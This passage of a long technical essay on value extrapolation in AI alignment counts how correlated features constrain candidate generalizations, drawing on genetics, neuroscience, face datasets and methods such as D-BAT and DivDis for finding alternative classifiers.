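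*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an essay from the same project, raises the most serious objection. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, and the essay gives a case where nearly identical predictions are not enough. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50. About 50 bits of evidence would therefore bring either of them to the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the full million bits, while Bob's is empty, and each latent meets the two conditions almost perfectly.

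The essay also proposes a partial repair that constructs the latents differently. In the example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what any value of a latent implies about the channel, although they still disagree about which values to expect. The general guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubted that the original result needed repair, because a single decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole system. That may be right about science, but it does little to resolve the problem for value extrapolation. A person and an AI system can agree on every familiar case and still differ slightly over how likely a mechanism is to fail, and the example depends on this kind of difference.

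### Counting broken links

Neither account gives a number of combinations. The count below uses a simple model and is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published source. Suppose n binary features form a tree in which the root has no cause on the list and every other feature copies its parent. The tree has n − 1 links. When all the links work, the features are either all present or all absent, so only two combinations occur.

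A link is broken in a given situation if the feature below it differs from its parent. Anyone who knows the value of the root and which links are broken can work down the tree and fill in every other feature. Each combination also corresponds to only one such description. The number of combinations with exactly j broken links is therefore

2 × C(n − 1, j),

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j links out of n − 1. The factor of two is for the root, which may be present or absent. Adding this up over every possible j gives 2^n, as it should. With 30 features there are 2 combinations without a break, 58 with one break, 812 with two and 7,308 with three.

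| Links broken at once | n = 30 | n = 60 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At most one | 60 | 120 | 200 |
| At most two | 872 | 3,542 | 9,902 |
| At most three | 8,180 | 68,560 | 323,600 |
| Any number | 1.1 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

If at most k links break at once, the count for n features grows roughly like 2n^k/k!, which is polynomial in n. Doubling the features from 30 to 60 multiplies the count by about eight if up to three links can break, but by about a billion if any number can.

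Causal structure holds the count down only if the limit on broken links stays fixed as the list of features grows. If each link instead breaks independently in 5% of situations, the number of broken links tends to grow with the list. With 30 features, 95% of situations have at most three broken links, but with 100 features only 26% do. The number of candidate extrapolations then grows exponentially, as it does with noisy copies.

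The count also holds only for a single root. If r features have no causes on the list and fixed rules determine all the others, the formula becomes 2^r × C(n − r, j). Six roots and 24 dependent features give 1,600 combinations with at most one break, compared with 60 for a single root. Each unrelated feature, such as the earlier one based on the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, adds a root and doubles the count.

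Causal structure can reduce the number of feature combinations and still leave many candidates. Suppose a tree has 30 features and at most one break, and each candidate value requires some subset of the features. If the tree is a chain, a break divides it into a front part and a back part, so two candidates can disagree only if they differ in the first or last feature they require. That leaves 465 candidates out of about a billion. If the tree is a star, in which 29 features copy the root directly, any one copy can be missing while everything else is present. These situations can tell almost any two candidates apart, and about 537 million remain.

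The number of labels needed falls much more reliably than the number of candidates. In the star, 30 well-chosen labels identify the required subset, and ten are enough in the chain. Even if any rule could be right, people would have to label only the 58 combinations with a broken link, instead of over a billion.

But people can choose those situations in advance only if they know the tree, and they cannot learn it from completely correlated data. For any division of the features into present and absent groups, there is a tree in which a single link joins the two groups, and breaking that link produces that combination. So a person who has seen only "all" and "none" cannot rule out any of the 2^n combinations, even assuming that at most one link will break.

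### Do mechanisms break a few at a time?

Schölkopf and colleagues propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only some of the causal mechanisms behind it. They derive it from the more general principle that the mechanisms in a system are autonomous, so changing one does not change another or give information about it.

Weather stations in Austria and Switzerland illustrate the principle. The two countries have stations at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. If we describe the data in causal order, as altitude and then temperature given altitude, we have to change only the first part when moving from one country to the other. Describing temperature first and then altitude given temperature would require changing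 both parts.

A lasting change of this kind is easier to deal with than the table's count would imply, once people know where it happened. If three known links in the tree stop working and the features below them vary freely, the tree splits into four blocks. Each block is present or absent as a whole, which gives 16 combinations and 15 candidates that require one or more of the blocks. The table's figure of 8,180 is much larger because it covers every possible choice of three links.

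Sparse changes can also help locate the causal links. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) compare data from several environments and score causal graphs by how few mechanisms must have changed between environments. They prove that their method finds the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. They also note that nobody can learn from environments that change in arbitrary ways, but that isn't evidence that changes are sparse.

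Researchers rely on the idea that real changes are sparse much more than the evidence justifies. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) lists seven works whose reasoning the hypothesis captures, but a popular assumption can still be false. To test it directly, researchers would need to draw up causal graphs before many real shifts and count how many mechanisms changed in each. The weather stations only illustrate the principle, and even there Schölkopf and colleagues say only that the mechanism "may be (close to) invariant".

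The hypothesis is also hard to refute as worded. It covers "small" changes, and if a change counts as small only when it involves few mechanisms, the hypothesis is true by definition. It does not cover large changes, which matter most for value extrapolation.

Autonomy does not guarantee sparseness either. Mechanisms that do not influence each other can still fail together if one event affects them all. When a service moves from video calls to text messages, the AI system loses access to smiles, posture and tone of voice at once. Whether such a change is sparse depends partly on how someone has drawn the graph. It counts as three breaks if each signal has a separate link, but as one if all three depend on a node for "the system can see and hear the person".

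### A search through 2^n causal graphs

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports an early machine learning experiment that involved an exponential number of candidates. It studied systems that learn to act by copying an expert. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict the expert's braking well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. When the dashboard is covered, the same network has to watch for pedestrians, and it drives better.

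They found signs of the problem in earlier driving research too. In a realistic driving simulator, a network with access to the car's recent path predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered only about half as much distance as the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions on average (6.5 against 3.4).

If the system observes n components of a situation, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2^n possible causal graphs. This is the earlier count of required subsets, plus the empty subset. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act under any of these graphs, rather than one network per graph. For each training example, they drew a random list of n ones and zeros, multiplied the components by it to hide some of them, and gave the network both the result and the list.

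The second step was to find the right graph by intervention. In one version, the system looked for situations where the graphs led to different actions and asked the expert what to do there. In the other, it picked a graph, acted on it for an episode and recorded the total reward. The method couldn't test every graph when n was large, so it gave each component a weight and scored a graph by adding up the weights of the components it included. With 30 components, it needed 30 weights instead of about a billion separate scores.

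The tests used two simulated control tasks, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and Hopper (making a one-legged robot hop), and three Atari games. In each, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the system could see, as a stand-in for the brake light. This made ordinary imitation much worse. On the two control tasks, letting the system act and recording its rewards brought performance close to what it was without the added information after tens of episodes, and the method identified the true causes. A rival method, which trains a system to produce behaviour that resembles the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

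For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed the images into 30 or 50 components. With 50 components, there are about 10^15 possible graphs. The method removed the damage in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of success.

The method also depended on having the right features. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three components, so that each mixed causes with irrelevant information, the reward after expert queries was −165 instead of −140. They acknowledged testing their solution only in fairly simple, artificial settings.

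Later researchers looked for less demanding ways to remove the misleading features. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with systems that copy the expert's previous action. Because the misleading feature is known in advance, the method doesn't need to search over graphs, and the system never has to act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the state in which a task begins. Their method needs no expert queries or rewards, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple control tasks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) cites a study of the same problem, causal confusion, in systems that learn a reward from people's preferences.

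The 2019 result is encouraging for value extrapolation because an exponential number of candidates did not require an exponential number of tests. This is largely because each component has a single weight. That works well when each component helps or hurts mostly independently of the others, but it can fail when two components matter only in combination.

### When a few combinations determine the rest

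Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, prove a general result about such limits on interaction. They consider conditions that can each be on or off, such as drugs that a patient may or may not take. The conditions affect a hidden state, and the hidden state produces what we observe. If S is the set of conditions that are on, the probability of a hidden state c has the form

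p(c | S) = exp(Σ h_T(c)) / Z(S),

where Z(S) makes the probabilities add up to one. The sum runs over the groups T within S that appear on a fixed list of groups that may interact. Each h_T is the contribution that the group T makes by acting together. If a group is on the list, all its subgroups must be too.

The theorem is that any two models of this kind that agree on every combination on the list also agree on all the others. With three conditions and no interactions beyond pairs, for example, the sum for all three together is

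L(123) = L(12) + L(13) + L(23) − L(1) − L(2) − L(3) + L(none),

so seven observed combinations determine the eighth. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Thirty conditions have about a billion combinations, but 31 are enough if the conditions do not interact, 466 if they interact only in pairs and 4,526 if they interact in groups of up to three.

If several interventions each change a different causal mechanism and leave the rest alone, their effects on the log probability add up. Observing each intervention on its own is therefore enough to predict their combined effect.

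Both results assume the limit on interactions, and we cannot confirm it from the observed combinations. Yi and colleagues note that without some such structure, a model can fit every observed condition and still behave in any way under a new one. They also assume that every hidden state has some chance of occurring under every combination of conditions. The tree of perfect copies violates this assumption if we treat its features as the hidden state, while a tree with slightly noisy copies satisfies it.

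The theorem predicts what the world will be like under new combinations of features, but not how good those combinations are. Similar algebra works for values, though. If the value of a situation is a sum of contributions from single features and pairs of features, the values of 466 combinations determine the values of all billion combinations of 30 features. The vanadium collector, who wants rocks that are both small and rich in vanadium, has a value of this kind. A causal graph of the outside world cannot show whether human values in general have so few interactions, because that depends on people.

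### Which node do people value?

Even someone who knows the whole causal graph may not know which feature a label was meant for. Larsen and Lifland describe the first problem on which Aligned AI tested its methods. In the training images, lions are always in the desert and huskies are always in the snow, so a classifier may learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Suppose we also know that an animal's species determines where it lives, which in turn determines the background. We can then predict that a lion in a snowy zoo would break the link between species and background, but we still don't know whether the label "lion" was meant for the animal or for the desert.

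In a tree of 30 features, every node is a candidate for what people value. Breaking one link splits the nodes into two groups. If a single feature decides the value, a label for that situation eliminates one group. The graph shows which situations would be worth labelling, but people have to supply the labels.

De Haan and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their question had a factual answer. Something in the situation caused the expert to brake, and the simulator's reward showed when the system had found it. One could look for the causes of people's labels the same way, but the cause of a label may differ from what the labeller cares about. If labellers judge happiness by smiles, then smiles are the true cause of their labels, and even a flawless causal analysis would lead to the conclusion that good means a smile.

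## How strongly are real features correlated?

The populations with perfect blocks, noisy copies of a common cause and trees of links were all invented. Measurements of genomes, neurons and photographs of faces show which of them real features resemble. In each case, the number of combinations might still grow exponentially, but more slowly than 2^n, or correlation might end exponential growth altogether.

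### What a sample can show

A million examples contain at most a million different combinations of features, however many features there are. If the features were independent and each present half the time, the number of combinations seen would grow exponentially up to about twenty features and then level off, which could be mistaken for an effect of correlation. The entropy measured in the sample is also limited, to about 20 bits.

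When a measurement has many features, no data set can be large enough to estimate the probabilities of all their combinations directly. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) makes this point about biological networks with many components.

Repeats in a sample are more informative about how many combinations exist than the number of different combinations in it. If m combinations are equally likely, a sample of N independent examples contains about N²/2m matching pairs. A million examples would contain about one match if there were 500 billion combinations, and about 500 if there were a billion. When some combinations are more common than others, the rate of matches gives Jost's effective number of order 2. Repeats can therefore reveal a count far larger than the sample, but they provide little information about rare combinations.

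### Everyday objects

The best-known claim that real features are correlated comes from psychology. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) wrote that creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, and that some combinations of attributes are rare or never occur. They used this to argue against the view that people divide the world into categories arbitrarily, which they said would be reasonable only if every attribute were equally likely to occur with every other.

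To test this, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object at three levels of generality, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Categories at the middle level, such as "chair", were the most general ones whose members share many attributes.

The result is good evidence that features are correlated, but it provides little evidence about growth. Rosch and colleagues rejected complete independence, which almost any correlation is enough to refute. Features that copy one common cause with 5% errors are also bundles in their sense, and the number of combinations of such features still grows exponentially.

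Psychologists have since collected much longer lists, known as feature norms. One widely used set contains 2,526 features for 541 concepts, such as "dog" and "chair", from about 725 participants. These features produce at most 541 combinations, or about nine bits, because the set has only 541 concepts. That limit would be the same for any features, so it isn't evidence that the features are strongly correlated.

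Feature norms also leave out most of the variation that produces new combinations. They record what is typical of a kind of thing, so a robin has the feature "flies", although nestlings and injured robins don't fly. Value extrapolation has to deal with such exceptions. The norms also drop any feature that only a few participants mention.

Experiments based on such norms show that people know about these correlations. *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts* used norms for 190 natural kinds and artifacts, and reports that correlations between properties affected people's performance when verifying that a thing has some property. In a second experiment, people saw one word shortly before another. For artifacts, the number of individual properties shared by the two things named predicted how quickly people responded.

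These experiments measure what people know, not how many combinations of features exist in the world. Combinations are probably less restricted in artifacts than in living things, because a designer can put wheels on a chair or a camera in a doorbell without waiting for evolution. The form with the "satisfied" button is also an artifact, and whoever runs the service can change when it appears.

### Haplotype blocks

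Geneticists understand well both the mechanism that keeps the number of combinations small and the one that makes it grow again. A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where individuals differ. Most of the common variants have two versions, so each of these can serve as a binary feature. People have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and the combination of versions along one copy is called a haplotype.

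A new variant arises by mutation on a single copy of a stretch of DNA, which already has some combination of older variants. If descendants always inherited that stretch whole, each mutation would add only one new combination. Then n variants that each arose once would form at most n + 1 combinations, rather than 2^n.

Recombination removes this limit. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of a chromosome exchange segments, so a variant from one copy can end up beside variants from the other. The exchange rarely separates variants that are close together. A stretch of chromosome with little sign of past recombination is called a haplotype block.

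Gabriel and colleagues found in 2002 that most of the human genome divides into such blocks. According to *1000 human genomes carry widespread signatures of GC biased gene conversion*, which summarises their result, very few common haplotypes in each block account for about 90% of chromosomes. That later study examined 50 neighbouring variants at a time, which could form about 10^15 different haplotypes, but its sample of 1,092 people had only 2,184 haplotypes in total. A haplotype counted as common if it occurred at least 100 times, so there could never be more than 21 common haplotypes in one place, however varied the rest were.

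*A fast-linear mixed model for genome-wide haplotype association analysis* divided 482,858 variants from across the maize genome into 90,770 blocks. With haplotypes rarer than 2% merged into one, 85% of the blocks had three to six haplotypes, and none had more than thirteen. The average block had 5.3 variants and 4.8 haplotypes, while 5.3 independent variants would give about 40 haplotypes.

These numbers are low partly because of how the method defines a block. It ends a block when two variants show all four of their possible combinations, ignoring any combination below a 1% cutoff. If no two features in a group of n ever show all four, the group can have at most n + 1 combinations, so the number grows at most linearly with n instead of exponentially. The largest maize block, with 71 variants, could have at most 72 haplotypes if the rule held exactly, compared with 2^71 if the variants were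 independent.

If the maize blocks combined freely, their haplotype counts would multiply to give up to about 2^204,000 combinations for the genome, compared with 2^483,000 if the variants were independent. As in the earlier example with perfect blocks, correlation lowers the exponent, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the amount of DNA because more DNA contains more blocks.

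Block size also depends on ancestry. *An evaluation of the performance of HapMap SNP data* compared part of chromosome 1 in several populations. In a sample from Shanghai, the average block was 30.5 thousand DNA letters long and contained 5.5 variants. Samples from Beijing, Tokyo and people of European ancestry were similar. In a Yoruba sample from Nigeria, the average block was 18.6 thousand letters long and contained 3.4 variants. The usual explanation is that the other populations descend from small groups that left Africa with only some of its haplotypes, so they retain fewer traces of older recombination.

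Even between the Shanghai and Beijing samples, only 38% of the Shanghai blocks had exactly the same variants as a Beijing block, although haplotype frequencies within those shared blocks were almost the same. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since block borders are often unstable, as *Evaluation of sample size effect on the identification of haplotype blocks* notes.

Differences in ancestry can make genetic predictions less accurate. A variant that predicts a disease in one population may have no effect itself, and may predict the disease only because it is in the same block as a variant that affects the disease. In a population where recombination has separated the two, the prediction gets worse or fails. But data from that population can show which variant matters, because some people there have one without the other.

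### Neurons in the retina

Weak correlations can have large effects when there are many of them. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 neurons in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond windows and noted whether each neuron fired in each window. For 90% of the pairs, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.1, far below the 0.81 in the earlier common-cause example.

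In the recordings, ten of the 40 neurons fired in the same window several times a minute. If the neurons had been independent, this would have happened about once every three weeks. One particular pattern in a group of ten neurons occurred once a minute, rather than the once in three years expected if they were independent.

Schneidman and colleagues then tried a model that matches how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together, and is otherwise as random as possible. For ten neurons, this pairwise model needs 55 numbers, while a full description of the 1,024 possible patterns needs 1,023. The pairwise model captured about 90% of the total correlation.

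Pairwise correlations aren't enough to model larger groups of neurons. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) studied up to 120 neurons and found that from 40 neurons on, the model also needed a term for how many fire at once. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review of such models, stresses that treating neurons as independent already fails visibly with ten neurons, even though the pairwise correlations are weak.

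Correlation reduces the effective count less than these dramatic failures suggest. In groups of up to 15 neurons, the largest that could be sampled directly, total correlation grew almost exactly as the square of the group size. Simulations suggested that this continues up to 40 neurons. If the trend continued further, total correlation would equal the sum of the neurons' separate entropies at about 200 neurons. This implies that correlation removes only about 5% of that sum for 10 neurons and about 20% for 40.

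Most of the reduction occurs because the neurons are usually silent. A neuron that fires in 4% of windows, which is within the measured range, has 0.24 bits of entropy. Forty such neurons would have an effective count of about 830 even if they were independent, compared with a trillion for forty evenly balanced features. Removing 20% of that entropy lowers the count to a little over 200.

At 200 neurons, the same trend would leave no entropy, so the network would "freeze" into a single pattern. Schneidman and colleagues acknowledged that this does not literally happen, since the neurons' activity keeps changing, but they concluded that groups of this size must be very strongly ordered.

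The trend has to fail well before that point, for a reason that Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, explain. If a is the average entropy of a single neuron, the extrapolated joint entropy of N neurons is roughly

H = aN − aN²/200.

The extrapolated joint entropy reaches zero at N = 200, but it peaks at N = 100 and then falls. Joint entropy cannot fall as neurons are added, so the quadratic growth of total correlation must slow down before the group reaches about 100 neurons. The extrapolation counts the information in each pair separately, but in a large group that information overlaps, since two neurons that both predict a third often provide the same information about it.

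Roudi and colleagues also show that total correlation grows this way in almost any population while the average number of neurons firing per window is well below one. That average was about 0.35 in the salamander study, so we can infer almost nothing about large groups from the early trend. Roudi and colleagues add that joint entropy typically ends up growing in proportion to the number of neurons, even in highly correlated systems. The evidence from neurons therefore suggests that correlations lower the exponent but don't end exponential growth.

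Counting patterns directly would not settle the question, even with longer recordings. An hour contains 180,000 windows, so recording each possible pattern of 40 neurons once would take about 700 years.

### Labelled photographs of faces

Image collections with labelled attributes let us count directly how often attributes occur together. MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled for 40 binary attributes such as whether the person smiles or is bald.

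| Attributes counted | Possible combinations | Most that the photographs could show | Combinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 262,144 | 202,599 | 3,690 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 202,599 | 96,486 or 115,114 |

The figures 3,690 and 96,486 come from *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* (Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues, 2017). The higher count for 40 attributes comes from *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). Neither paper explains the difference.

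The photographs show 3,690 combinations of the 18 attributes, which corresponds to at most 0.66 bits per attribute. If each attribute were independent and present half the time, the same number of photographs would show about 141,000 combinations. Correlation is only part of the reason for the difference, since some attributes, such as baldness, are also rare.

With 40 attributes, the sample is too small to show how much correlation slows the growth. On Vedantam and colleagues' figures, the 22 extra attributes multiply the count by about 26, while 22 independent ones could multiply it by four million. But the collection has too few photographs to show an increase of more than 55 times, even if the extra attributes were independent.

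The combinations remain very varied, even though some repeat. Yang and colleagues report that the most common one occurs 358 times, and that the ten most common together cover less than 1% of the photographs. Even if all the other repeats were as concentrated as their figures allow, the effective count within the collection would be about 24,000. So the count is still growing at 40 attributes, and these figures don't indicate where it would stop.

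Labelling errors increase the number of combinations. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people label attributes independently. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. For high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face, the two agreed half the time, no better than chance. Random labels for these three attributes can multiply the number of combinations by up to eight, even if the faces don't differ.

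Vedantam and colleagues found nine photographs labelled as bald and not male, all incorrectly. An AI system trained on this collection would still receive them as examples of bald women. Because of such errors, the true number of combinations for 40 attributes could be lower than the published counts. It could also be much higher, because the collection is too small to show every combination.

### Features that bear on values

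None of these measurements counts combinations of features that matter to a value such as happiness. CelebA records whether people smile, but not whether they are happy or would say they are, and celebrities often smile because someone is photographing them.

A comparable study would record many signs of happiness in the same people and add them to the analysis one at a time to see how much entropy each contributes. With a million people, it could track the growth in entropy only up to about 20 bits. It would also need repeated ratings of the same cases to separate real exceptions from mistakes in the records.

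Until someone makes such a measurement, it is most reasonable to expect that correlations lower the exponent but don't end exponential growth. Exponential growth ends inside a haplotype block because inheritance copies the whole stretch of DNA almost without error, and no mechanism copies smiles, words and clicks that faithfully.

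## How do trained systems extend a label that several features fit?

Training an ordinary classifier produces only one of the candidates that fit the labels, however many there are. If a hundred networks trained on the same examples all behave alike once the features separate, training may favour a few bundles of features so strongly that the other candidates hardly matter. Alternatively, training may have settled on one candidate in these runs, even though a different network or different data would produce others.

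### Which feature does a network pick?

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) built training sets in which two features predict the label equally well. In one of them, each handwritten digit has its own colour, so every 1 is pink and every 5 is orange. They trained a network in the usual way, to minimise errors on the labels, and then tested it on digits in random colours. It got 12.3% right, compared with 10% for random guessing, so it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes.

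In another dataset, a handwritten 0 always appears with a photograph of a car, and a 1 always appears with a truck. When only the vehicle determined the correct answer, systems trained on these pairs were 50.0% accurate, the same as guessing. Researchers call this tendency to rely on the feature that is easier to learn simplicity bias. It can lead a trained system to ignore an equally informative feature completely.

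In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several perfectly correlated cues. The networks consistently favoured some cues, such as colour in pictures of simple shapes and ethnicity in photographs of faces. The researchers also found that far more parameter settings rely on the favoured cues than on the others. If we count rules, "colour" and "shape" are one candidate each, but training searches through parameter settings, and many more of those implement "colour".

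Training a second network from a new random start doesn't reliably reveal the other features that fit a label. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) independently trained two networks on pictures in which waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. The networks were right only 34.8% of the time on the combination they handled worst.

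Trained networks don't always rely on a single feature, though. In a smaller test with three features, the independently trained networks each relied on a roughly equal mix of all three. Because the networks resembled each other, comparing them would not have shown that each feature alone fit the label.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Unlabelled data can show which candidates are worth separating, as Armstrong's double-digit pictures illustrated. He told AXRP that this idea came from building image classifiers.

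Lee and colleagues give an exact version. They start with all the functions that make almost no errors on labelled data, and count two as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. This is much like the earlier convention of ignoring combinations that never occur, except that the differences that matter now depend on a particular collection of unlabelled examples.

Two methods from 2022 use such a collection to find more than one candidate. D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree*, trains classifiers one after another:

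1. Train the first classifier on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. Train a second one on the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled data.
3. Choose between them with some labelled examples from the new setting.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "good" for an unlabelled example, the penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the classifiers give different answers when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. If the first assigns probability 1 to an example being good, the penalty is 0 when the second assigns probability 0, 0.69 when it assigns 0.5, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.99.

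Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains all its classifiers together as separate output layers ("heads") on one shared network. Each head has to fit the labels. On the unlabelled data, training pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that one head's prediction gives no information about another's. Lee and colleagues don't reward disagreement itself because a head that always predicts the opposite of another relies on the same feature. An optional loss term keeps a head from making the same prediction for every input.

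People then label the examples on which the DivDis heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. One head may learn the animal and the other the background, and one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between them.

| Training set, and what decides the test | Method | Usual training | With disagreement |
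|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape decides | D-BAT | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit with clothing, clothing decides | D-BAT | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Digit with vehicle, vehicle decides | D-BAT | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Digit with vehicle, vehicle decides | DivDis | about 50% | over 75% |
| Birds and backgrounds, worst combination | DivDis | 34.8% | 82.4% |

These accuracies are for the better of two classifiers, so they depend on someone identifying which one is better. That took few labels on the birds, where DivDis with four labelled examples from the new setting did better than two rival methods with 128. But on a version of the CelebA photographs in which the correlation is strong but incomplete, DivDis was right in 55.0% of cases in the worst group, compared with 81.1% for a rival method tuned with labels for every group.

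The networks that learned only the colour or only the digit could therefore have learned the other feature from the same labels. A modest change to the training revealed a candidate extrapolation that the usual training had hidden.

### From two features to many

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT works in a simplified case with two features. If colour and shape both predict the label perfectly and the first classifier uses only colour, the best second classifier uses only shape. The proof requires unlabelled examples in which one feature appears without the other.

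A short calculation, which neither paper makes, shows that the result doesn't carry over to three features. Suppose the features are a smile, the words "I am happy" and a click, all eight combinations occur equally often in the unlabelled data, and the first classifier uses only the smile. D-BAT then rewards a second classifier for contradicting the first on all six mixed combinations, those with some features present and others absent. The rule "good means the words" contradicts the first classifier on only four of them. To contradict it on all six, the second classifier needs a strange rule, under which a person's state is good if all three features are present, or if the smile is absent and at least one of the others is present. With only two features, this rule is the same as "good means the words", so the two-feature theorem doesn't reveal the difference.

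DivDis rules out many candidates but doesn't single one out. With three features, nine of the 64 candidates are perfectly independent of the smile rule and call half of the combinations good. These nine include the rule that uses only the words and the rule that uses only the click. With ten features, about 2^1012 of the 2^1022 candidates meet the same conditions. Training classifiers to differ therefore does little to reduce the number of candidates when any rule is allowed, and a network ends up with a sensible second rule only if sensible rules are easier for it to learn.

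Lee and colleagues trained twenty heads at once on points in a plane, where each head had to be a straight dividing line. Together the heads covered the whole range of lines that fit the labels. This is encouraging, but a straight line is a very restricted kind of rule, and the points had only two features.

### What the unlabelled data have to contain

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested how much D-BAT and DivDis depend on the unlabelled data. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They varied the share of unlabelled examples on which the misleading rule and the intended rule agree. D-BAT worked best when the rules never agreed, and DivDis when they agreed on half the examples. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the rules always agreed, both methods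 did no better than chance, because nothing in the unlabelled data could distinguish the rules.

In practice, features that went together in the labelled data will usually still go together most of the time. In the earlier example, smiles and clicks agree 90% of the time, so the smile rule and the click rule share 0.53 bits of information. DivDis penalises shared information, so the two rules people have in mind would score worse than a pair of strange but independent rules. Strong correlations lower the effective number of candidates, but they also make the remaining ones harder to find.

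Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, designed a test for this difficulty. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces Happy Faces, a collection of photographs with a word written across each face. In the labelled set, "HAPPY" is written on every smiling face and "SAD" on every other face. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being told in which unlabelled pictures the two conflict.

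An algorithm does better on the benchmark if it needs fewer conflicting pictures. In Aligned AI's comparison, DivDis tended to work best when about half the unlabelled pictures were in conflict, as expected of a method that aims for independence. Aligned AI also tested two of its own unpublished methods, one tuned for cases where conflicts are rare. An algorithm can score 0.75 by behaving mostly at random, so only higher scores are informative.

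The benchmark doesn't measure how the number of candidates grows, because its designers decided in advance that there were two features to find. Even with two features, it leaves out candidates such as "the face smiles or the word is HAPPY". One reader suggested sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and building the two classifiers from those. The reader added that if this failed, a system that must be ready for every possible split would need more than two classifiers.

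In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the company's technology to a more realistic case, based on an apocryphal story about the Pentagon. In the story, a network trained to detect tanks in photographs taken in different weather learned to detect the weather instead. The researchers trained an image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness, but failed on pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated.

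Their algorithm found a second hypothesis, and a person could tell that this hypothesis was about tanks from just the two pictures on which the hypotheses disagreed most. They reported that the second classifier sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly, but gave no accuracy figures and few technical details. A reader who asked how the method worked was referred to earlier posts and a forthcoming paper. The demonstration shows that the approach can work on one set of photographs, but not how often it would fail.

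Armstrong and Gorman returned to the problem in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). Selective disagreement means that classifiers should differ on some new inputs but not all, which suits settings where the features still agree on most new inputs.

Badly chosen unlabelled data can also create a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if telling labelled from unlabelled pictures is easier than learning a second feature. The second classifier can then keep using the original feature on familiar pictures and reverse its answers on unfamiliar ones, which is the same kind of candidate as in Filan's Bitcoin example. In their own test on the digits with vehicles, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures contained frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks.

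*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to diversify an ensemble without a separate unlabelled dataset. This makes diversification more convenient, but when two features always agree in the training pictures, examples where they differ must still come from outside those pictures.

### The learner's built-in preferences

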